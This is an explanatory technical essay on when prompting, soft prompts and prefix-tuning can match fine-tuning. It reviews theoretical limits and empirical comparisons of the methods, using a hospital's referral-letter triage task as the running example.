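Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat pretraining as practice on many tasks at once. A task $\tau$ here is a source of text with its own statistics, such as film reviews in French or the tosses of a biased coin. The training text carries no label for its task, so a model that predicts well has to infer the task from what it has read so far. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss does this by Bayes' rule:

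$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_\tau p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}, \tau)\; p(\tau \mid x_{1:n})$$

It averages the forecasts for all the tasks, weighting each by the task's probability given the text so far. That probability starts at the task's share of the pretraining data and rises if the task makes the observed text likely.

A prompt is extra evidence for this calculation. Suppose that in pretraining, 90% of referral letters were followed by a summary and 10% by an urgency label. If the hospital's prompt is 50 times as likely when the task is labelling as when it is summarising, the odds of labelling become 0.1 × 50 to 0.9, and the probability of a label rises to 85%. The prompt has made labelling the more probable task without teaching the model anything about how to do it.

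Real models at best approximate this ideal, because their size, data and training are limited. Genewein and colleagues expect better models to come closer.

In this account, an optimal prompt exists if the target is a single task that had some probability in pretraining. A long enough text typical of that task makes every other task improbable, so the model predicts as well as if it had known the task from the start. Such a prompt may not exist when the target is a mixture of several tasks, even if each was in the pretraining data, or when it includes a substantially new task, one that calls for behaviour unlike that of any task in pretraining.

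### Coins

Take a model pretrained on tosses of coins with every possible bias, all equally common. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the ideal forecast for another head is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Now suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prefix of eight tosses with one head gives 2/10 = 0.2, which is exactly right for the next toss. But the model is still learning, and if that toss comes up heads its forecast jumps to 3/11, or 0.27. A prefix of 998 tosses with 199 heads also gives 0.2, and one more head then moves the forecast only to 0.2008. The prompt gets as close to optimal as anyone likes, provided it is long enough. (A bias of exactly 0.2 may never have come up in pretraining, but its close neighbours did, so it doesn't count as new.)

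The trouble starts when the target is one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, picked at random before each sequence. The ideal predictor for this target begins at 0.5 and quickly works out which coin it has. After ten heads it is almost certain of the 0.8 coin and forecasts 0.8. The pretrained model gives 11/12, because it still thinks a coin with a bias of 0.95 is possible. A balanced prefix pulls its forecasts back towards the middle:

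| Heads in a row so far | Ideal forecast | Pretrained model, no prefix | With a prefix of two heads and two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

This prefix nearly corrects the forecast after ten heads but worsens the forecasts after one head and after two. A longer balanced prefix makes the model even slower to identify the coin, and an unbalanced one makes the forecast for the first toss wrong.

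No other prefix does better, because none can give the model's distribution over biases the right shape. After a prefix with $a$ heads and $b$ tails, the probability the model gives to each bias $\tau$ is proportional to $\tau^a(1-\tau)^b$. This curve never has more than one peak, and it gets narrower as the prefix gets longer. The target has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with nothing in between. Over a typical long run of tosses from the 0.8 coin, the pretrained model still settles near 0.8, but this mismatch makes it take longer.

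The result depends on what was in the pretraining data. If the model had seen only coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both possibilities open. An unusual prompt can make a model less certain. Suppose 1% of the coins in pretraining always landed tails and the rest were fair. Seven tails in a row would raise the probability of a trick coin from 1% to 56%, so the model would go from nearly certain that the coin was fair to almost evenly split. Genewein and colleagues regard such cases as rare and somewhat artificial, and show that typical prompts narrow the range of tasks.

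They tested the theory on two small networks, a transformer with one attention layer and an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time). Both had learned from random coins. For the single coin, none of the 64 possible prefixes of six tosses made either network optimal, but a soft prompt of six vectors did. For the two-coin target, the soft prompt improved on the untuned networks but fell short of the optimum, even when extended to 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the transformer and retraining only parts of the input and output layers on the LSTM. These methods change how the network revises its forecast after each toss, which a prefix cannot change.

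The Bayesian account does not cover soft prompts, because a trained vector does not match any toss in the network's training data. In one experiment, a soft prompt even made an untrained transformer with random weights predict the two-coin target almost optimally, although its predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 50 tosses used for tuning. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. It is therefore somewhat surprising that soft prompts failed exactly where the theory predicts that ordinary prompts will fail, and nobody has proved that soft prompts must fail there.

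It is hard to say what this means for a large language model. Its pretraining data include textbooks on probability, and a user can write that the coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, so the mixture may already be a familiar task. Genewein and colleagues construct an idealised predictor of this kind, which treats the prefix as a program for computing the desired mixture, so a prompt can produce any mixture of coins. They also concede that it is hard to tell what counts as substantially new when nobody knows exactly what the pretraining data contain.

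### Finding the best hard prompt

Even if a good prompt exists, the user has to find it. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard. A fast method that always found it could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems quickly, and hardly anyone expects one to exist.

Yu and colleagues' proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, into a prompting problem. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values for a list of variables that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". They build a transformer with one token for each variable. A variable counts as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the prompt, and the transformer produces the right answer only if the prompt satisfies every condition. Anyone who could always tell whether such a prompt exists could therefore solve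 the puzzle. The proof works even for a single question with a single right answer.

This result concerns the best possible prompt in the worst case. It does not establish how hard it is to find a good prompt for an ordinary model, and Yu and colleagues say that it does not extend to methods that settle for a local optimum, as practical ones do. It also does not favour fine-tuning, because finding the best weights for a neural network is NP-hard too. Computer scientists have known this since the late 1980s, and gradient descent still finds good weights.

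### Too short and too long

Yu and colleagues also study what hard prompts can achieve, assuming the best prompt can always be found. They fix the weights and let the prompt grow with the length $\ell$ of the longest answer, up to $c\,\ell^d$ tokens for constants $c$ and $d$. For certain sets of questions, no transformer can then reach a given loss on every possible set of answers, whatever the constants. The proof uses two questions for which the model's outputs become more similar as the prompt gets longer, so the model can't answer both well.

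The impossibility result requires answers of unlimited length. Yu and colleagues prove nearly the opposite for answers with a maximum length. Someone who knows any suitable set of questions in advance can build a transformer that can be prompted to give any set of answers to them. The hospital's answers are one word long, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to its task.

Prompts much shorter than the answer fail because their influence fades. Attention is a weighted average, and in a fixed network one token can outweigh another only by a limited factor. As the answer grows, the prompt becomes a vanishing part of what the model reads, and the average loss per token approaches what it would have been with no prompt. There is also a simple counting argument. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ prompts of 10 tokens and $10^{500}$ answers of 100 tokens, so short prompts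 cannot single out most of the long answers. (Almost all of those answers are gibberish that nobody wants.)

Prompts much longer than the question and answer fail in the opposite way. They take up nearly all the attention, and the model gives almost the same answer to any two questions of the same length that end in the same token. The theorem, as Yu and colleagues state it, covers only answers that are longer than the question, so it does not apply to the hospital, even though the 240,000 tokens of labelled letters would be 400 times as long as the new letter.

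Both theorems apply only beyond some length, which depends on the network and could be enormous. If one token's attention score exceeds another's by 10, the softmax gives the first token $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the attention. Ten prompt tokens with that advantage would still get half of the attention in a text of 220,000 tokens. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues show this only for transformers they designed.

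They also tested four language models on 90 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The short prompt was a request for a strict step-by-step proof. The medium one was a hint for the problem at hand, and the long one contained the hints for all 90 problems.

| Problems solved at the first attempt, of 90 | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
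| Short prompt | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

This is weak evidence about prompt length because Yu and colleagues condensed each hint from the problem's own solution. The medium prompt therefore gives away the main idea, and anyone who could write it would not need the model. The long prompt led models to apply the wrong problem's hint, but it still beat no prompt by a wide margin, which could not have happened if it had obscured the questions. The short prompt left every count unchanged, both here and when each model had ten attempts, which is also odd because the models sample their answers at random.

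A last result concerns overfitting. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a prompt of up to $L$ tokens and a vocabulary of $T$, the share of cases the model handles well on $N$ examples differs from its true share by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt N}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For a 500-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 and the hospital's 400 letters, the limit at 95% confidence is 10.8. Since a difference between two shares can never exceed 1, this guarantees nothing. Getting the limit down to 0.05 would take about 19 million letters. The formula is so pessimistic because it covers every possible prompt of that length on any transformer, and in the worst case a prompt really can memorise: on a specially built transformer, about 170 tokens would be enough to fit 400 examples perfectly and fail on nearly everything else. The hospital compares a few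 dozen readable prompts, and its 100 test letters will give it a far better idea of how the winner performs.

### What a prefix does to attention

Soft prompts can steer a model in many more ways than hard ones. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, a single hard token can select at most $V$ different behaviours. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, constructed a transformer in which one trained vector can select any of the $V^V$ ways to assign an output token to each input token. With three tokens, there are 27 behaviours instead of three. They found a similar though much smaller difference in a real model. Using each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as the whole prompt produced 24,426 different continuations, while varying a single vector produced at least 46,812.

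Prefix-tuning goes further by adding trained vectors at every layer. In Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), performance dropped significantly when they trained only the vectors at the input. Lengthening the prefix improved results up to about 200 vectors for summarising and 10 for describing tables in words, after which they got slightly worse.

Petrov and colleagues explain what even these prefixes cannot do. When a model processes the token at position $i$, an attention head divides its attention among the tokens of the input, with a share $A_{ij}$ for token $j$. Its output $t_i$ is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by these shares. A prefix vector $s$ takes a share $a_i$ for itself and leaves the rest to the input, which gives

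$$t_i' = a_i\, W_V s + (1 - a_i)\, t_i$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that turns a vector into its value. The head produces its old output on a smaller scale, plus a push in the direction $W_V s$, which is the same for every input. Only the size of the push varies.

Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to "headache" in a referral letter, 0.1 to "sudden" and 0.3 to everything else. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the shares become 0.3, 0.05 and 0.15, and "headache" still gets six times as much as "sudden". Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so that "sudden" gets more attention than "headache". A longer prefix can shift the head's output in more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that attention was spread over the prefix vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input, so the model hardly used the extra directions.

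In their simplest experiment, they trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. When they then tried to make it sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning reached 0%, because the head attends to the smallest digits first and a prefix can't change that. Another small transformer had learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Without a prefix, the input didn't indicate which task to do. A prefix of just one vector was enough to select any one of the four, with at least 90% accuracy.

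A deeper model with the same four skills could also combine them. With a prefix, it sorted the digits and added one to each in 93% of cases, though the model itself had never been trained on that combination. It scored only 1%, again with a prefix, on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs, which none of the four tasks had taught it. A lack of trained parameters does not explain this failure, because in a four-layer version of the model, a rank-1 LoRA adapter reached 92% accuracy on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

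This is the clearest example of a weight change achieving something that a prefix did not. However, the models were tiny and trained on four tasks, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the result applies to models pretrained on vast amounts of data.

### A different diagnosis

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, agree that prefix-tuning does badly on modern language models but dispute the reason. They report that a prefix changes the attention pattern considerably in deep models, and they show this with heat maps of the last layer of Llama 2 7B for two inputs. They also measured the similarity between a Qwen2.5 model's internal representations before and after tuning, where 1 means no change. It was 0.998 after LoRA and 0.824 after prefix-tuning with 32 vectors, and it fell further with longer prefixes.

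Two heat maps are weak evidence, and the similarity scores measure representations, so the attention pattern can only be inferred from them. The finding is also less of a contradiction than it appears, because the formula above holds for one layer with a given input. A push in the first layer changes the second layer's input, so the attention there can shift, as Petrov and colleagues had already shown in their own paper. They argued that the shift is limited. With two attention layers and nothing between them, a prefix can make a token more or less prominent overall, but it cannot create a new rule for which pairs of tokens match. Real models have further processing between the layers, and nobody has shown how much of the limit remains when that processing is included.

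*PrefixMemory-Tuning* blames the share $a_i$. If the prefix is long compared with the input, $a_i$ is large and the input gets too little attention. If the input is long, $a_i$ is small and the prefix has hardly any effect. This is much the same trade-off that Yu and colleagues later proved for very short and very long hard prompts. The proposed remedy takes the prefix out of the competition for attention and adds a trained term to the head's full output:

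$$t_i' = t_i + \phi(q_i)^\top M$$

Here $q_i$ is the token's query, $\phi$ is a fixed function and $M$ is a trained matrix. On questions about dates, Llama 2 7B scored 21.3% with ordinary prefix-tuning, 67.4% with LoRA and 71.2% with the new method, using one training example per class in each of up to five rounds. Averaged over three datasets and two models, the new method scored 29 points higher than prefix-tuning and 8 points higher than LoRA.

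The new method scores better, but it isn't clear why. It removes the competition for attention and also replaces a short list of vectors with a more flexible matrix, and either change could account for the gain. The appendix also gives only one learning rate, 0.00002. If every method used it, it probably lowered LoRA's scores, since LoRA tends to need a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, and it may have lowered ordinary prefix-tuning's scores too. In any case, $M$ is a new set of weights inside the model, so the new method is really an adapter.

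The disagreement matters when a soft prompt fails. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the failure probably means the model lacks a skill the task needs. If dilution is the cause, the model may have the skill, and the prompt was too weak for the length of the input. A LoRA adapter's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because the adapter could have taught the model the skill or brought out one it already had.

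### Proofs that prompting can do everything

Other theorems appear to show that prompting has no limits. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) that there is a transformer that can approximate any function from sequences to sequences, given the right soft prompt, as long as the function has no abrupt jumps. Petrov and two co-authors proved a similar result for prefixes in 2024, a year after describing the limits of prefixes. Another proof shows that prompting is Turing-complete, which means that a single transformer can carry out any computation with the right prompt.

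Wang, Chauhan and colleagues show how this is possible by rounding all inputs and outputs to a grid, so that only a finite number of functions remain. Suppose the input is two numbers between 0 and 1, the output is two more, and the grid has steps of 0.1. There are then 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, which gives $100^{100}$, or $10^{200}$, possible functions. A prompt of 200 numbers with ten possible values each can take $10^{200}$ forms, one for every function. The prompt is in effect a table with the right output for every input, and the transformer's layers only look up the entry.

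The same paper also proves that, for a given single-layer transformer and under mild conditions, there are simple sets of examples that no soft prompt of any length can make it reproduce. This is compatible with the universality result because the universality proof uses weights chosen so that the network will follow any prompt, while the proofs of limits take the weights as given, as users must in practice. Yu and colleagues make the same point about the proof of Turing-completeness, which also relies on a specially built transformer. Petrov and colleagues' limit on attention is also consistent with the universality result, because a network that only looks up entries in its prefix never needs a new attention pattern.

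The difference is similar to that between a computer, which is designed to run any program it receives, and a pocket calculator, which is not. Large language models have become fairly good at following written procedures, although pretraining doesn't aim for this, and they are much better at it than a transformer that has only learned to sort digits. We cannot tell from the proofs how close a particular model comes to the computer. If the hospital's rules for urgency fit on a page, the model only needs to be able to read and apply them, and a prompt may work as well as fine-tuning. If the clinicians judge by a pattern that none of them can describe, nobody can write the rules down, and the model has to learn the pattern from the 400 labelled letters.

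## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same tasks

A fair comparison between prompting and fine-tuning uses the same model and the same labelled examples, and puts similar effort into each method. Early comparisons often used very different models, such as GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, for in-context learning and RoBERTa-large, which is about 500 times smaller, for fine-tuning. Some concluded that fine-tuned models perform worse on inputs unlike their training examples.

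Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the two methods on models of the same size. They adapted seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, with 16 examples for each method. In one task, RTE, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. They were then tested on sentence pairs that share most of their words, which a model that relies on word overlap tends to misjudge. On these pairs, fine-tuning led by 12 points at 6.7 billion weights and by 11 at 13 billion, but in-context learning led by 2 at 30 billion. A fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion weights did about as well as a prompted one with 30 billion, so the earlier contrast was largely due to model size.

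In-context learning was still at a disadvantage in these tests. OPT accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so even 32 RTE examples didn't fit in the prompt. Current models accept hundreds of times more, and later studies could give both methods the whole training set.

### An invented grammar

Fine-tuning can also do worse than in-context learning. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, reported that in-context learning picked up hidden patterns much better, even when fine-tuning used thousands of times more examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, object that studies with this result typically trained the model badly, for example with a single pass over the data.

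Ghosh and colleagues wanted a task that no model could have seen in pretraining, so they invented languages. In one of them, a rule replaces one symbol with either "6 5" or "6 4 5", with equal probability, and higher-level rules fix the order of these pieces. They drew between 1 and 1,024 strings from each language and either fine-tuned a model on them or put them in the prompt for in-context learning, with no instructions in either case. They tested 18 open-weight models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

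Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the model could tell a correct string from one made incorrect by a single edit. They scored this with the AUC, the probability that a random correct string gets a lower loss than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect learner gets 1. The loss on new strings alone is a poor measure here, because it also falls for strings that are almost correct.

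With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. In-context learning results varied far more. With up to 32 examples, the most that all the models could process, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in most models, and its lead grew with more examples. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B came close to fine-tuning with in-context learning alone, though.

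The lead disappeared when the test strings came from a slightly different grammar. Both methods then performed about equally, and they did well only on the grammar nearest to the original. In-context learning also depended on which tokens the language used, and did worst with those the models had barely seen in pretraining. It might have the same problem with hospital letters full of local codes.

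The experiment leaves out one of the main strengths of prompting, since a user who knew the grammar could write it in the prompt. It also puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because Ghosh and colleagues chose the best number of passes for each run but did not search thoroughly for a learning rate, and a poorly chosen one can lower scores by several points.

### Facts and what follows from them

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, instead tested whether a model that learns a set of facts can answer questions about their consequences. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the facts or put them in its prompt, then scored it on multiple-choice questions whose answers the facts imply but never state.

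The simplest test used fictional celebrities. For one group, the training data always gave the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The test gave the description and four names to choose from. The model was right almost every time when the prompt contained all the training data. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it consistently chose names that had appeared as answers during training.

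Two other small datasets used nonsense words so that pretraining could not help. One had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The other had 69 pairs of statements, and the model had to draw a conclusion from each pair. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance here, perhaps because some conclusions follow the same word patterns as the premises, but in-context learning did much better.

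The largest dataset was closer to a real body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. In-context learning was moderately better overall, although the prompt held only an eighth of the articles. This time, the fine-tuned model got some reversals right. If the training data state that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second fact gives the model another way to infer that eagles are birds. Both methods did badly on categories for which the articles gave only one fact, the parent category.

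Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a model to write out what follows from each sentence, and from each article in the light of all the others, and added the results to the training data. From "trillips are taller than zax", for instance, the model would write "zax are shorter than trillips". Fine-tuning on the larger dataset matched in-context learning in the celebrity test and beat it in many of the others. However, the prompted model had already made the inferences, and fine-tuning stored them. A question about a reversal is then close to something the fine-tuned model has practised, so this isn't quite the same as teaching it to reason from its facts.

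Suppose the hospital trains a model on a staff handbook that states "Dr Osei's clinic takes all suspected strokes". The model may then fail when someone asks which clinic takes suspected strokes. The hospital could keep the handbook in the prompt, or have a model rewrite each rule in several directions before training.

These results come from one family of models, and they varied even within it. On some tests, including the syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. In-context learning also scored considerably lower when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. Such words seem to hurt in-context learning, so its advantage over fine-tuning may be larger with real names.

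### Same accuracy, different errors

Even when prompting and fine-tuning are equally accurate, they can make errors on different inputs. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each pair labelled "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line through the grid of all 10,000 pairs separated the two labels. Both methods received the same examples in the same order, up to 200 per label, and reached similar accuracy at a similar speed.

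In-context learning did best when the line was horizontal, vertical or diagonal. A diagonal line corresponds to asking which number is larger, a comparison the model learned well in pretraining. When the true line was somewhat off the diagonal, the model answered as if it were closer to the diagonal. Fine-tuning also did better on horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines, but showed less of this bias toward the diagonal.

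The order of the examples also mattered for in-context learning. If the two labels strictly alternated, the model continued the alternation and gave every new pair the same label, whatever its numbers. Longer patterns had little or no effect. The hospital should therefore shuffle its labelled letters before putting them in a prompt.

The differences were greater inside the model. After fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers collapsed onto two directions, one for each label, and lost most other information about the numbers. In-context learning kept much more of that information. LoRA reduced the collapse, but its activations still resembled those of full fine-tuning more than those of in-context learning. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this loss could explain why fine-tuned models generalise less well from few examples, but they observed only a correlation, on one kind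 of task.

### New facts, new formats and new skills

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they asked the model to learn. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model new facts and asked questions that required combining or reversing them. A model can do this more easily with facts in its prompt than with facts stored in its weights by training. Ghosh and colleagues gave the model a new pattern and tested it on more cases of the same pattern, which suits fine-tuning as long as there are enough training examples.

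An extra experiment by Lampinen and colleagues fits this account. They invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on taking a derivative. In-context learning was better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily. If the model only has to learn an output format, a few examples or one line of instructions are often enough, and many of the gains from prompt optimisation come from teaching the model a format.

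*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting and fine-tuning with different numbers of examples. The tests used 23 reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard and the open-weight Gemma 2 models, with no written instructions. A third method combines the two by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contain solved examples, then giving it such examples again in use. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

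| Method | 2B, 30 examples | 9B, 30 examples | 27B, 30 examples | 2B, about 150 | 9B, about 150 | 27B, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

In-context learning beats fine-tuning at every model size with 30 examples, but with about 150, fine-tuning is ahead by 8 to 13 points because the extra examples didn't improve in-context learning. The hospital has 400 letters, so if its task behaves like these, fine-tuning should do better than examples alone. A prompt with good written rules is a stronger alternative to fine-tuning than examples alone, but Bornschein and colleagues didn't test one.

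They also suggest a way to choose the learning rate and the number of passes without setting letters aside. The model predicts the label of each letter before it trains on that letter, and the hospital keeps the settings with the best running total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{letters } 1 \text{ to } i-1)$$

Every letter serves first as a test and then as training data. The total includes early predictions, made when the model had seen almost no data, so it can rank settings but doesn't estimate the finished model's accuracy. The hospital still needs its 100 test letters for that.

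### Prompt optimisers against preference training

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. For each pair the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the trained model makes the better answer relatively more likely than the original model did.

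Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, compared DPO with several prompt optimisers on five benchmarks. Their optimiser builds a pool of 100 prompts, tries each new one on three questions, and fully validates only 20. In the version below, a small neural network chooses most of the 20, favouring prompts that look promising or differ from those already tested.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen3.5-9B, average | Improved on the starting prompt, of 10 cases |
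|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 19.41 | 41.38 | |
| MIPROv2 | 22.57 | 40.86 | 6 |
| GEPA | 21.29 | 43.02 | 5 |
| New optimiser | 22.80 | 45.68 | 10 |
| DPO | 21.01 | 39.99 | 3 |

DPO performs poorly, but it had less data than the prompt optimisers. Most benchmarks provided 150 training questions, and the prompt optimisers could also use 300 validation questions to choose the best prompt. DPO used the model from the end of the second training pass, without comparing it with earlier versions. Its learning rate of 0.000005 is low for a LoRA adapter, and Zhou and Cheng report no search for a better one.

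DPO probably also had too few useful pairs. The model wrote four answers to each training question, and a question gives a useful pair only if some answers are better than others. On the hardest benchmark, Llama started at 9.33% accuracy. If all the questions were equally hard, it would get all four answers wrong on 68% of them. Some are much harder than others, so the true share is probably higher. These results are good evidence that an afternoon of prompt optimisation can beat a quick attempt at preference training, though Zhou and Cheng note that they did not match the costs.

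### Improving the prompt and the weights together

Someone with access to the weights can combine prompting and fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) introduced BetterTogether, which optimises the prompt, fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts with that prompt, and then optimises the prompt again for the new weights. The first step can be essential. With a plain prompt, Llama 2 7B got no answers right when classifying flowers by their measurements, so there were no successful attempts to fine-tune on until prompt optimisation had raised its score.

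Some combination of weight training and prompt optimisation had the highest score in seven of nine tests, but most of the gain came from the prompts. On HotpotQA, Mistral 7B went from 17.2% to 22.9% with weight training alone, 33.8% with prompt optimisation alone and 37.6% with the full sequence. With Llama 3 8B, the best combination scored 46.7%, slightly below the 46.9% from prompt optimisation alone.

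A follow-up, *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025), replaced the simple fine-tuning with GRPO. It used two models with about 8 billion weights on three tasks: sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, hiding private details, and finding Wikipedia articles relevant to a claim. It also recorded the computing time.

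| Method | Average score | Gain in points | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 66.3 | | |
| MIPROv2 | 70.0 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| GRPO | 71.2 | 4.9 | 37.4 |
| MIPROv2, then GRPO | 73.4 | 7.1 | about 39 |

The two gains are mostly additive, which suggests that the methods fix different problems. But GRPO took 27 times as many GPU-hours as MIPROv2 for a slightly larger gain. The bank questions, with 250 training examples, are the closest of the three tasks to sorting referral letters. On these questions, prompt optimisation added only about one point for either model. GRPO added five points for Llama and almost nothing for Qwen, and combining the two methods added about five points for each model.

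Tiwari and colleagues alternate prompt optimization and reinforcement learning throughout training. Every six training steps, GEPA finds a new set of four or eight prompts for the current model, and the attempts at each problem are split equally among them. The combined method matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the steps on two tasks, and in about 70% of the steps on the third. Curves fitted to the scores level off 3 to 8 points higher with the combined method, though this estimate extrapolates beyond the end of training.

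The combined method also changed the model less. At the same score, its token probabilities had moved up to 70% less from the original's, measured by KL divergence. This helped with later training. After reinforcement learning alone on mathematics, the model could hardly learn to check claims, and its accuracy on that task fell to about zero within 40 steps. The model from the combined method learned the task nearly as well as the original model. If the hospital plans to retrain one model for several jobs, it could benefit from leaving part of each job to the prompt.

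An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the code around the model that runs its tools, selects what goes into the prompt and determines when to stop. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) alternate short periods of weight training with a search for better harness code. They tested this method with small Qwen3.5 models on questions that need a search engine, mathematics and chess puzzles. It beat weight training alone and harness search alone by 8 to 24 points, and beat a version that could change only the prompts and the weights by 4 to 13 points.

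Whether the harness or the weights held the system back depended on the task. For the search questions, a better harness alone matched the best result of weight training with far fewer attempts. In mathematics, harness search achieved almost nothing without a little weight training first. Kim and colleagues report each method's best test score from any point in its run, so all the scores are somewhat too high, especially in mathematics, where the test uses problems from only two years of the AIME competition.

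### A small tuned model or a large prompted one

In practice, the hospital may be choosing between a small open-weight model that it can train and a larger closed one that it can only prompt. Bornschein and colleagues ran this comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 72.8% with up to 30 examples in its prompt and 76.6% with up to about 150. With 30 examples, only the largest Gemma 2 model came close, scoring 72.3% with the combined method. With about 150, the combined method raised the 9B model's score to 78.7% and the 27B model's to 81.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning left Gemma 2 behind Gemini at every size.

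All of these models date from 2024, and both open and closed models have improved greatly since. Current closed models may solve many of these tasks from a description alone, so fine-tuning would add little. A small fine-tuned model is more likely to be competitive when the task depends on local judgement, as the hospital's task may.

The hospital can settle the question only by running both models on its own letters, and 100 test letters may not be enough. Suppose only the tuned model is right on 9 letters and only the prompted model is right on 3. The tuned model leads by six percentage points, but two equally good models would split those 12 letters at least this unevenly about 15% of the time.

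### When training repays its cost

Fine-tuning can also save money if it lets the hospital shorten its prompt. Five example letters of 600 tokens add 3,000 tokens to every call, and a tuned model may not need them. If training costs $C$, it has paid for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{p\,(3000\,c + 600) - 600\,p'}$$

calls, where $p$ is the price per input token for the original model and $p'$ the price for the tuned one. The factor $c$ accounts for prompt caching, which means that the provider stores its work on the repeated part of the prompt and charges less for it. Without caching, $c$ is 1. The formula counts only input tokens, since a one-word answer costs almost nothing.

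Prices differ between models and change often, so this example assumes round prices of one dollar per million input tokens for both models, a tenth of that for cached tokens, and three dollars per hour for an H100. At these prices, dropping the five letters saves 0.3 cents per call without caching and 0.03 cents with it.

| One-time cost | Calls to break even, no caching | Calls to break even, with caching |
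|---|---|---|
| One GPU-hour, 3 dollars | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 37.4 GPU-hours, 112 dollars | 37,000 | 370,000 |
| Staff time, 1,000 dollars | 333,000 | 3.3 million |

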